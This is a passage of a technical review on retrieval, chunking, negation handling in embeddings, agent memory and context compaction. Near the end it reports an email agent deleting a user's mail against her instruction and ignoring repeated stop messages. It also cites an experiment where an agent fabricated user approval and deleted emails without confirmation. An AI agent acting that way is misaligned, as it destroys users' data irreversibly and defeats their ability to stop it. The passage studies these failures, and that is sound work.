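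Late chunking reverses the usual order. As *Late Chunking* describes it, the embedding model first processes the entire document and produces a vector for every token. Each of these vectors reflects the surrounding text, so the one for "It" in the stroke sentence can carry information about drug A. Only then does the system apply the chunk boundaries. For a chunk c that contains |c| tokens, it averages their vectors:

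v(c) = (1 ÷ |c|) × Σ hₜ, summed over the tokens t in c,

where hₜ is the vector of token t. Ordinary chunking can use the same average, but it computes each hₜ from the chunk alone.

Late chunking doesn't need a language model to write anything, so it can neither drop a qualifier from the text nor restore one. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) explains that the system applies the boundaries "in the embedding space, not the raw text space". After a successful search, the model that writes the answer still receives only "It did not reduce strokes", as it would have without late chunking.

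Late chunking may bring the kidney sentence's vector closer to those of questions about drug A, but it does not link the sentence to the result it limits. Many of the embedding models used for late chunking also accept only about 8,000 tokens, so a longer document must be processed in separate windows, and a caveat in one window does not affect the vectors in another.

### Tests of added context

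*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* introduced ConTEB, a benchmark of eight search tasks in which information from elsewhere in the document should help. The scores below are nDCG@10, which is 100 when the right chunk ranks first and falls as it moves down the top ten.

| Method | Average of 8 tasks | Football | Insurance | Covid-QA | Indexing time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chunks | 52.0 | 19.1 | 12.4 | 61.7 | 18 ms |
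| Contexts written by a model | 72.4 | 53.9 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 1,891 ms |
| Late chunking | 61.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 16 ms |
| Late chunking with extra training | 75.6 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 15 ms |

All four rows use the same type of embedding model. The gains are largest where the researchers deliberately made the chunks hard to understand on their own. In the football task, they had a language model remove explicit mentions of the article's subject from every chunk but the first, then asked questions that named the subject. In the insurance task, they wrote questions that are ambiguous to anyone who does not know how the document is organized. These tasks show that the repairs work on lost references, but they do not measure how common lost references are in ordinary documents.

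Late chunking can make medical search worse. On Covid-QA, it lowered the score by almost 22 points. The researchers found that many of the dataset's questions match technical terms in the right passage, so information from the rest of the paper mostly adds noise. Extra training recovered much of the loss, but the score stayed below that of plain chunks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, found a similar split when they compared six ways of cutting documents, each with and without late chunking. They used six collections to test how well the methods found the right document, and 100 literary works to test how well they found the right passage within a book. The table shows the average change in score from late chunking.

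| Embedding model | Across a collection | Within a book |
|---|---|---|
| Jina-v2 | +6.4% | −5.2% |
| Jina-v3 | +6.1% | −29.8% |
| Nomic | +2.8% | −53.2% |
| E5-large | +6.0% | −3.8% |

Much of the gain from late chunking across collections came from propositions. Their scores rose by 16% to 27%, but they had started lower than any other method, 18% to 22% below ordinary paragraphs. For paragraphs, the average gain was close to zero. Propositions' low starting scores also conflict with Chen and colleagues' results from Wikipedia. Many of the Wikipedia questions were about particular people, places and things, for which a single fact may be enough, whereas the newer collections include financial discussions and arguments.

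Zhou and colleagues suggest that late chunking makes a document's chunks more alike, because they all absorb its general theme. That makes it easier to identify the document but harder to tell its parts apart. To retrieve a caveat about kidney disease, a system must find the right trial report and then pick out one sentence from dozens of chunks that now all resemble "drug A, hypertension, trial".

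Training does not fully remove the problem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval*, examined 6,976 questions for which the specially trained late chunking method had failed to rank the right chunk first. In 82% of them, another chunk from the same document scored higher than the right one. One question asked how many goals the footballer Gonçalo Ramos scored in the 2019–20 UEFA Youth League, and a passage about his 2022–23 season outranked the correct one. The two passages differ mainly in a scope restriction, the season. A similar error in a trial report could return the 52-week result for a question about 12 weeks. Their training method ranked the correct passage first for the Ramos question and raised the ConTEB average from 76.7 to 78.6.

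### Where to cut and what to add

Adding any text to a chunk changes its vector, so a better score does not prove that the added information was useful. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) controlled for this by putting the title and section headings in front of each chunk, then repeating the test with headings from other documents. They used 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 papers on language processing, and kept the average chunk size the same across the main comparisons.

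The scores on the papers use a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards chunks for covering new parts of the evidence.

| Chunks | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size windows | 0.098 |
| Cut by section, with the wrong headings | 0.109 |
| Fixed-size windows, with contexts written by a model | 0.114 |
| Cut by section, nothing added | 0.117 |
| Cut by section, with the right headings | 0.125 |

The content of the added text matters, since the right headings helped and the wrong ones did harm. But most of the improvement over fixed-size windows came from splitting the document between sections. Model-written contexts did not make up for badly placed splits, and they also take up space. When the researchers limited the retrieved text to 512 tokens, including the contexts, fixed-size windows did better without them (0.052 against 0.046 on the papers).

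Kuehlkamp and colleagues also tried selecting the most promising sections first, then searching only those. This lowered the scores on both collections because the first step often discarded the section that held the evidence. A caveat in a section titled "Limitations" seems especially likely to be lost this way, since little in a question about efficacy would lead the system to select that section.

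All these differences are small, and the researchers did not test whether they affect answers. But headings are already in the document, so adding them to chunks takes no extra writing and carries no risk of a model inflating a claim. A label such as "Trial of drug A > Methods > Exclusions" would restore most of the context that the kidney sentence lost.

In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing eight methods on up to 6 million documents. Contextual retrieval, late chunking and semantic chunking rarely did significantly better than simple token or sentence chunks. Adding the document's title was cheap and performed well in most settings. They estimated that writing contexts for 10,000 documents through a commercial service would cost about $10 to $15. At that rate, the cost is modest for a hospital's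 trial reports but substantial for a collection of millions.

These results do not necessarily contradict ConTEB. Caspari and colleagues counted any chunk from the right document as correct, and a document usually has at least one chunk that names its subject. ConTEB counts only the right chunk and concentrates on chunks that are unclear alone. A sentence about exclusions or dropouts is more like ConTEB's chunks, because it often does not name the drug. Added context may therefore help more with caveats than the large comparison suggests, though nobody in these studies tested that directly.

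### The caveat that no score counts

All these benchmarks measure whether a search finds the passage or document that answers the question, but not whether it also finds the caveat. For the question "Does drug A lower blood pressure?", the answer is in the chunk about systolic pressure. A system that ranks this chunk first gets full marks wherever it ranks the kidney exclusion. The number of lost caveats could therefore have fallen, stayed the same or risen alongside Anthropic's 67% reduction in failures.

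Kuehlkamp and colleagues' score comes somewhat closer, because it rewards a system for finding every piece of evidence. For 43% of the questions about papers, the annotators marked more than one paragraph as evidence. If they had marked a limitation, a system that missed it would lose points. But they marked what answers the question, and a reader who asks about a result seldom asks about its limits.

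Legal cross-references offer a better starting point because they mark which passages belong together. Jalocha and Michelsen built their test from seven long Danish and seven long Polish legal documents. Each question has a target passage that a reader can recognize as the answer only after looking up another passage it refers to. Under one Danish provision, the state pays for the consulting function "according to section 163", but only in section 163 can the reader learn that this means free advice for families of children with disabilities. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded every question for which an ordinary keyword or embedding search put the target in the top ten, leaving 158 in Danish and 300 in Polish.

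When the large Qwen model wrote the contexts, the best search ranked 55% of the Danish targets and 59% of the Polish ones in its top ten. Plain chunks would have scored zero because of how the researchers selected the questions. The quality of the contexts mattered far more than the choice of embedding model. When a smaller Qwen model wrote the contexts, the figures fell to about 40% and 42%, but a weaker embedding model changed almost nothing. Jalocha and Michelsen read the contexts for 12 questions that both kinds of search still missed. Some described the wrong topic, others were too vague, and several only paraphrased the chunk.

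The test still does not show how often a search returns an exception along with its rule. Its questions reuse wording from the passage that the target refers to, so that passage is often easier to find than the target. For 33 of the 46 valid questions sampled, the embedding search ranked at least one such passage above the target. A doctor's question about drug A has the opposite bias, because it resembles the claim rather than the caveat.

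The thesis also covers only targets that point to other text. Many legal exceptions name the rule they modify, while the rule gives no sign that an exception exists. Jalocha and Michelsen list this reversed case as a possible extension. It is closer to a medical paper, where the limitations section refers back to the results but the abstract does not refer to the limitations. The thesis reports only how often the top ten includes the target, but its data also label the passages the target depends on, so a follow-up could count how often the top ten includes both.

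## Retrieval: why search confuses a claim with its denial

Even when every chunk is intact and names its drug, a search can return the opposite of the finding requested. Suppose one trial in the hospital's collection found that "drug A reduced strokes" and another found that "drug A did not reduce strokes". A doctor searches for trials in which the drug failed to prevent strokes. An ordinary embedding model gives the two sentences very similar vectors, so the system may well rank the wrong trial first.

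### Why opposite claims have similar vectors

In symbols, the cosine similarity described earlier is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of products and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace the problem to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a model can learn what words mean from the words around them. "Reduced strokes" and "did not reduce strokes" both appear among drug names, doses and placebos, so a model that learns from context has little information to distinguish them. When the researchers tested MPNet, a strong general embedding model, "Global warming is real" had a higher similarity score with "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than with "There is no doubt that global warming is real"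 (0.78).

Later training could correct this but usually doesn't. Many embedding models learn from a contrastive loss, which falls as the model moves a text q closer to a matching text p⁺ and away from non-matching texts p⁻:

L = −log [ e^(sim(q, p⁺) ÷ τ) ÷ ( e^(sim(q, p⁺) ÷ τ) + Σ e^(sim(q, p⁻) ÷ τ) ) ].

The fraction is the matching text's share of the total weight, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the weights. Adeola (2026) set it to 0.05 in *Focus On Facts*, so a text whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight.

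In the basic version of this method, the non-matching texts are other examples from the same batch of training data. For a sentence about drug A and strokes, they might concern football or tax law, so the model can distinguish them by topic alone and rarely has to distinguish the sentence from its own denial. Petcu and colleagues point out that the loss pushes apart texts with different content, while a statement and its negation have nearly the same content.

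Other small changes of fact are just as hard to detect. Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of about 83,000 texts. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as a number, a quantifier or the name of a metal, and the other kept every fact but changed the style. In 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, a small embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. The test is harsh because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and the model did worse on the longest ones. Still, the result suggests that embeddings can miss a changed scope restriction as well as a negation.

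Search also has trouble with negation in the query. *NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model that matches text to pictures scored one picture 0.27 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe".

The similarity between a claim and its denial is sometimes useful. A doctor who asks "Does drug A reduce strokes?" needs to see the trials on both sides, and a search by topic can find both. The similarity becomes a problem when the question asks for only one side, or when so many documents repeat the claim that the few denials don't reach the shortlist.

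### The NevIR test

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme built NevIR, the standard test of this weakness, from pairs of documents that differ in a negation. Each document has its own query. An invented pair might look like this:

| Query | Document that should rank first |
|---|---|
| Which drug prevented strokes? | Drug A reduced strokes. |
| Which drug failed to prevent strokes? | Drug A did not reduce strokes. |

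A system passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random ordering would pass 25% of the time (½ × ½). A system that ignores negation scores much lower, because it ranks the same document first both times and so gets one of the two queries wrong. A score near zero therefore shows that the system almost always ranks the same document first for both queries.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reran the original tests and added newer models. The table groups the results by how each ranker compares a query with a document.

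| Type of ranker | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted keywords | 2.0% (TF-IDF) | 9.9% (SPLADE-v3) |
| One vector per text | 6.5% (DPR) | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| One vector per token | 12.8% (ColBERTv2) | 19.8% (ColBERTv1) |
| Cross-encoder, which reads query and document together | 24.9% (stsb-roberta-large) | 65.2% (a Jina reranker) |
| Language model that orders a list of documents | 11.4% (Qwen2-1.5B) | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

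The human score is 100%. OpenAI's larger embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, scored 22.6%, slightly below chance.

Unlike an embedding model, a cross-encoder can compare "failed to prevent" in the query directly with "did not reduce" in the document, which probably explains much of its advantage. Reasoning before answering also seems to help. The rerankers in *Rank1* (2025), which reason about one passage at a time, scored between 65.1% and 70.1%, depending on their size.

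The wording of the request may also matter. Llama 3 8B scored 74.0% when Truong and colleagues asked it which of two documents was more relevant. A similar Llama model scored only 29.7% when Van den Elsen and colleagues asked it to put the documents in order. All these models are now old, so the scores are better evidence about types of ranker than about the best current systems.

### When a collection contradicts itself

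NevIR compares two documents at a time. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests searches of whole collections that contain both a claim and its denial. It starts from six collections in which each topic has a list of claims that a full answer should cover. A language model wrote a denial of each claim, then edited documents that supported the claim to support the denial instead. In a sentence about a child's white blood cell count, for example, it changed "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated".

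The researchers added the roughly 63,000 edited documents to the originals and had each search cover both. They tested the embedding models Qwen3 and Jina, along with BM25, a standard keyword method that scores documents by how often they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. The table shows how far the average scores for the top 20 documents fell, with the average relative drop in brackets.

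| Measure | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, with less credit for repetition and low ranks | 0.083 (16.8%) | 0.140 (22.3%) | 0.146 (24.5%) |
| Share of claims covered | 0.145 (21.4%) | 0.18 (22.9%) | 0.18 (23.6%) |

Some of the drop was probably unavoidable, since more claims had to fit into the same 20 places. Coverage fell further with the embedding models, but the relative drop in the share of claims covered was almost the same for all three methods.

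Abrishamchian and colleagues also compared the scores of each original and its edited version. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% for Qwen3 and 56% for Jina. They conclude that BM25 separates the two versions better, but this doesn't show that it handles negation better. The topics did not favor the original claim over its denial, so scoring the original higher was not a correct answer, and the higher score may only reflect words that the edit removed. NevIR tests whether the ranking changes with the query, and TF-IDF, a close relative of BM25, passed only 2% of the time.

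The edits were also imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs to see whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim. One thought it had in 88% of pairs and the other in 58%.

### Training on negated and hedged sentences

If the training of embedding models rarely includes denials as wrong answers, one remedy is to add more of them. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For a sentence about a plane flying through clouds, one negated version was "The yellow plane is grounded", while a hedged version described the plane as "reportedly flying". They then created HedgeMPNet by training MPNet further with a contrastive loss, using the hedged versions as matches and the negated ones as non-matches.

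Its NevIR score rose from 8.10 to 40.56, but its general retrieval score fell from 43.10 to 35.75. The researchers also trained models on each kind of sentence separately to find out which were responsible. The retrieval scores below come from a smaller set of tests, so they differ from those above.

| Generated sentences used in training | NevIR | General retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.10 | 48.46 |
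| Negated only | 35.72 | 30.88 |
| Hedged only | 9.83 | 48.79 |
| Both | 40.56 | 34.61 |

The negated sentences produced most of the gain on NevIR but also caused the damage to ordinary search. Adding hedged sentences reversed a little of that damage.

Despite its name, HedgeMPNet is trained in a way that mostly works against distinguishing hedged claims from plain ones. "I will probably go to school" counts as a match for "I will go to school", so the loss moves their embeddings closer together. The method therefore teaches sensitivity to negation more than to hedging. The researchers acknowledge that none of their benchmarks explicitly measures hedging, and one benchmark, based on medical statements, gives a hedged version the highest possible target for similarity to the original.

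It often makes sense for a search to treat a hedged sentence as a match. A doctor who asks whether drug A lowers blood pressure should find the trial report that says it "may have" done so. But if the collection also contains a press release that says the drug "lowers" blood pressure, the search does not rank the trial report higher for its more careful wording.

Training directly on NevIR similarly weakens ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one embedding model to 50.1% on NevIR this way, but its score on MS MARCO, a large set of ordinary web searches, was then only 0.06. That score averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the top ten. The model had stopped matching exact names and favoured documents about other well-known people. Choosing the version that did best on both tests together gave a much better balance, with 48.9% on NevIR and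 0.20 on MS MARCO.

The gains also transferred poorly. When the researchers tested their NevIR-trained models on ExcluIR, a set of questions such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", only the cross-encoder improved. Adeola's training on altered facts raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37%, but made the model worse at finding texts with the same content in a large pool.

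### Adjusting scores without retraining

A new embedding model also means computing every vector in the collection again. Some methods avoid this by correcting the scores instead. Vexler and colleagues score a document against the main concept A alone, then against A and a second concept B together. The difference,

Δ = S(A and B) − S(A),

shows how much B adds to the match. Their method uses such differences to steer the ranking away from a concept that the user wants to exclude, and it raised accuracy on NevIR from 25.6% to 50.8%. *E-SENS* (2026) also leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty for similarity to the excluded concept. A larger penalty removes more unwanted documents but also more of the relevant ones.

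This penalty could be harmful when the caveat names the excluded concept. Suppose a doctor asks for trials of drug A "but not in patients with kidney disease". The doctor needs the sentence "Patients with kidney disease were excluded", but the penalty would push it down the list because it mentions kidney disease.

### Hedges are in the vector, but similarity does not show them

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how much a hedge changes a vector by comparing versions of the sentence "Alice's clearance is admin" in a small embedding model, BGE-small. Kwon wanted to check whether embeddings were to blame for the loss of hedges in AI agents' memory systems, the study's main subject, which the next section covers.

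| Version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| With "probably", "might" or "reportedly" | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Equally confident paraphrase | 0.90 |
| With "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| Different clearance ("viewer") | 0.86 |
| Negation ("not an admin") | 0.78 |
| With "but never verified" | 0.73 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

Adding a one-word hedge moved the vector no further than rewording the claim without changing its certainty. A longer warning that nobody had verified the claim moved the vector further than the negation did, so some expressions of doubt do affect similarity.

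Kwon then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of a vector v by a learned weight and adds the results:

score = w · v + b.

The probe classifies a sentence by whether its score is above or below zero. It separated hedged from confident sentences perfectly, even for people who were not in its training data.

Both results can be true because cosine similarity measures how far apart two vectors are but not in which direction they differ. If the vectors have length 1, then

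‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 sim(u, v).

A similarity of 0.92 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.40, and the paraphrase's 0.90 to a distance of 0.45. The hedge and the paraphrase move the vector about equally far, but the hedge moves it in a direction that the probe can learn to recognize and that similarity search does not use.

A search system could in principle run such a probe on every chunk while indexing, store the result as a label, and pass it to the model that writes the answer. Kwon's result is only weak evidence that this would work on real documents. The sentences were short and artificial. The test used new people but seems to have used the same hedging phrases as the training, so the probe may have learned those phrases rather than uncertainty in general. A real chunk may also contain both hedged and firm claims, and a single label would not show which claims were hedged.

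### Reading the question and passage together

Rerankers are the most direct remedy for retrieval's errors with negation, because they process the actual words. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers under more realistic conditions than NevIR's isolated pairs. They first searched 2,081 NevIR passages with a combination of embeddings, learned keyword weights and BM25, then used a reranker to score the top 20 for each query.

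| Method | Both queries right | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined search | 10.8% | 33.6% | 86.2% |
| With BGE cross-encoder | 43.4% | 57.0% | 95.1% |
| With Qwen3-14B | 59.0% | 59.2% | 92.8% |

Qwen3-14B, a language model that reasons before it grades each passage, was more accurate but far slower. On one graphics card, it took about 6.5 hours to rerank the results of 2,766 queries, or roughly 8 seconds per query. The BGE model scored all its passages in about 6 minutes. The timings cover somewhat different work, but the gap is large enough to matter in a hospital where a doctor is waiting for the answer.

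The cross-encoder also made more new mistakes than Qwen. When each query is counted separately, it corrected 788 of the combined search's errors but reversed 310 correct rankings, while Qwen corrected 753 and reversed 65. In 27% of cases, Qwen gave both passages the same grade, so they stayed in the original search order. These ties accounted for 61% of the remaining failures. In most of them, Qwen had given both passages the top grade, which its instructions reserved for passages that explicitly satisfy the query. A model can therefore read the words together and still miss which passage contains the negation.

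A search system can also get better at ordering the two passages in a pair while getting worse at finding the right passage overall. Bian and colleagues trained a small ranker only on the pairs. It ordered slightly more of them correctly than the combined search did (56.6% of queries against 52.3%), but the right passage's average rank fell from 4 to 92. A RAG system that gives the model only the top five or ten chunks would then usually miss it.

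Although the combined search made ranking errors, it placed both passages in the top ten for 93% of queries. The experiment did not test answers, but a system that passes on the top ten would usually give the writing model both passages, and the answer would depend on how well the model reads them. Reranking matters more when the system passes on only one or two passages, or when the collection is so large that other documents push the right one off the shortlist.

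### Searching separately for contradictions

A reranker can only reorder what the first search found. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues built a biomedical system that runs separate searches for evidence supporting a claim and evidence contradicting it (*Negation is Not Semantic*, 2026).

To find support for a claim, BM25 retrieves 100 documents, and a cross-encoder trained on medical searches picks the best three. To find contradictions, which are rarer, BM25 retrieves 1,000 documents, and the system splits them into sentences. It keeps only sentences that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of", from NegEx, a set of clinical rules. A small language model then checks whether each remaining sentence contradicts the claim, and the system returns the first three that do.

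The researchers compared five designs on 188 examples from SciFact, a set of scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts. Each design's score is the average, across the examples, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct document.

| Design | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negation-heavy queries per claim | 0.988 | 0.023 |
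| Embeddings, with separate searches and negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25, with separate searches and negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues blame embeddings for the failure of the design with 25 queries, but they also suspect its complicated scoring formula. The rest of the table gives little reason to prefer keywords. BM25 without the filter also did badly on contradictions, and embeddings with the filter did slightly better than BM25 with it. The separate searches and the filter seem to matter more than whether BM25 or embeddings supply the candidates. A better reason to choose BM25 was that the full system had to search 30 million PubMed documents, and storing and searching that many vectors would have taken far more memory and computing power.

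The results were much worse at that scale. In the official evaluation at TREC 2025, an annual competition for search systems, the contradiction search had an F-score of 8.57 out of 100. About 7% of the documents it returned as contradictions were contradictions, and it found 14% of those it should have. This was still the second-best result of any team. Several of the systems that scored best at finding supporting evidence found few or no contradictions.

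Because the filter relies on a list of negation patterns, it would also miss contradictions that contain no negation word, such as "Drug A increased strokes" when the claim is that the drug reduced them. The final check has only two outcomes, support or contradiction, so the researchers acknowledge that it misses partial support and effects confined to a subgroup. For example, a trial that found a benefit only in patients with healthy kidneys fits neither label.

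Sahoo and colleagues ran out of time to connect the contradiction search to the system that wrote their answers, so GPT-4o received only the supporting documents. None of its citations contradicted the sentence they were attached to. The system had never searched for studies that disagreed, but a reader could easily take the lack of contradicting citations as a sign that the literature agrees.

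## Repeated summaries, agent memory and context compaction

If a RAG system misses the kidney exclusion, the trial report is still in the collection, and a better search can find it. Once a summary that omits the exclusion has replaced the report, no later step can recover it. A model that works from the summary inherits its omissions and may add more.

Even a careful summarizer can lose a lot over several rounds. Suppose that each rewrite keeps a given qualifier with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that the qualifier survives k rewrites is

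pᵏ.

If a model kept 90% of qualifiers in each rewrite, 59% would remain after five rewrites and 35% after ten. Some wordings are easier to drop than others, so real losses are not independent and the true rate has to be measured in experiments.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase their own output, up to five times in all. They compared every version with the original, using the certainty measure described earlier.

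In the radiology data, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, that share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that became less certain hardly changed, and it stayed below 15% for every model except Llama, so the errors did not cancel out. In the science findings, most of the change in both directions came with the first paraphrase, and later ones added little.

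Belem and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the density of hedges and similar markers, which was 4.84 per 100 words in the radiology sentences and 1.54 in the science findings. A sentence with several markers can lose one at each step, but a sentence with a single marker can lose it only once. The researchers say that this does not establish the cause. The radiology sample was deliberately rich in hedges, so ordinary reports may have a lower density of markers and a smaller steady rise. The instruction in the science prompt to avoid copying phrases may also have caused most of the rewording to happen in the first step.

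The rise was slower than it would have been if the losses were independent. If each paraphrase had inflated 20% of the sentences that were still intact, 67% would have been inflated after five paraphrases. Evidently, some sentences are less prone to inflation, or later paraphrases reverse some of it. Nobody has run the same chain with human writers, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

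### Remarks that become facts

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or sending an email. Some agents keep information from one session to the next. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract "facts" from a conversation, and the agent retrieves them later.

Kwon's embedding probe suggested that a hedge survives when a system turns a sentence into a vector, but these two products dropped the hedge when they rewrote the sentence. In conversations Kwon constructed, someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin, and unrelated messages follow. By the time the agent has to decide on Alice's access requests, she has only the lower "viewer" clearance.

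When the conversation included the correction, both products, mem0 and LangMem, updated their records, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In the other version, Alice lost her admin role in a session that the products never received. Both products then kept a statement that Alice had been promoted to admin, with nothing to mark it as out of date. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

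Kwon used only four conversations per condition, with four requests each, and a single model made the decisions, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. They also combine two losses, the hedge and the time of the remark. "Alice is probably an admin" might have prompted the agent to check, but a hedged remark goes out of date as easily as a firm one. Recording when someone made the remark, a kind of scope restriction, would address the staleness more directly.

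### How compaction works

Agents also summarize within a session, because their history of messages, files and results can outgrow the model's input limit. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, compaction replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary. The shorter input also helps because response quality falls as a conversation grows.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) describes how popular coding agents do this. When the history reaches a threshold, such as 95% of the limit, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. The next compaction summarizes that summary along with everything since. The full history usually stays in storage, but the agent no longer sends it to the model.

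Summarizing the full history for every question would avoid the chain of summaries, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. Having Claude Fable 5 write a 100,000-token summary of it would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to repeat this for each question.

The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to one-way communication, a problem in computer science. One party has all the data and sends a single message to a second party, who must use it to answer a question the first party did not know in advance. The smallest summary that allows a given accuracy is therefore the same size as the shortest message that allows it.

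Users often cannot check what a compaction has dropped. OpenAI describes the compacted item its service returns as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. Where a user puts an instruction can also affect whether it survives. In Anthropic's Claude Code, most content loaded at startup, which can include a file of standing instructions, reloads automatically after compaction, but an instruction typed during the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

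### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting them anyway. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

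The explanation is Yue's own, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) notes. Losing the original instruction would not explain why the agent ignored the several new messages Yue sent telling it to stop. It continued until she reached the computer it was running on.

Prompted by the incident, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The history was compacted once, at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent a message that did not authorize any deletion, such as "Keep going".

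The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 runs five times, with a different message each time. The finding of no deletions before compaction is therefore based on 20 runs, and a true deletion rate as high as about one in seven could still produce that result.

The link between the lost instruction and the deletions is clearer within the sessions after compaction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

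When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it generated a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Keeping an instruction through compaction is therefore necessary, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

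### How often summaries lose instructions

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more widely. They define a side constraint as a user's requirement or preference about how to carry out a task. It continues to apply in later turns, and removing it leaves the main goal intact. They wrote 15 such constraints, including "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long histories of three kinds. An LLM judge checked whether the constraint was still present after compaction. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries they both examined.

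The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens, but those for GPT-5.4-mini had 220,000.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Delete less important tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
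| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure, that compactors kept 17% of the constraints, matches the plain average of these 24 results, which come from very different systems. The first two methods could hardly have kept an instruction from the first message. The open-weight language models average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%.

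The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. The heading helped with tool use and research but not with chat. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model could easily assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied, even though it was worded to cover the rest of the session. The chat results may therefore overstate the problem for a user who stays on one subject.

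Retention also fell as histories grew longer, because the summaries stayed about the same size. It reached about 90% with tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues suggest that models summarize text more reliably when it is close to the request for a summary. An instruction given at the outset, as Yue's was, is therefore the most likely to be lost.

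Real instructions were preserved slightly more often than most of the inserted ones. The researchers collected 126 constraints from descriptions of software problems that coding agents had worked on, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint while working.

To find out whether the loss changes behaviour, Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools, in situations where six of the constraints applied. It complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% with the compacted one. Without any constraint, it happened to do the right thing 27.8% of the time, and with the constraint repeated after the summary, it complied 99.7% of the time. The researchers combine such rates in a measure they call effective retention:

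effective retention = (compacted − no constraint) ÷ (repeated − no constraint).

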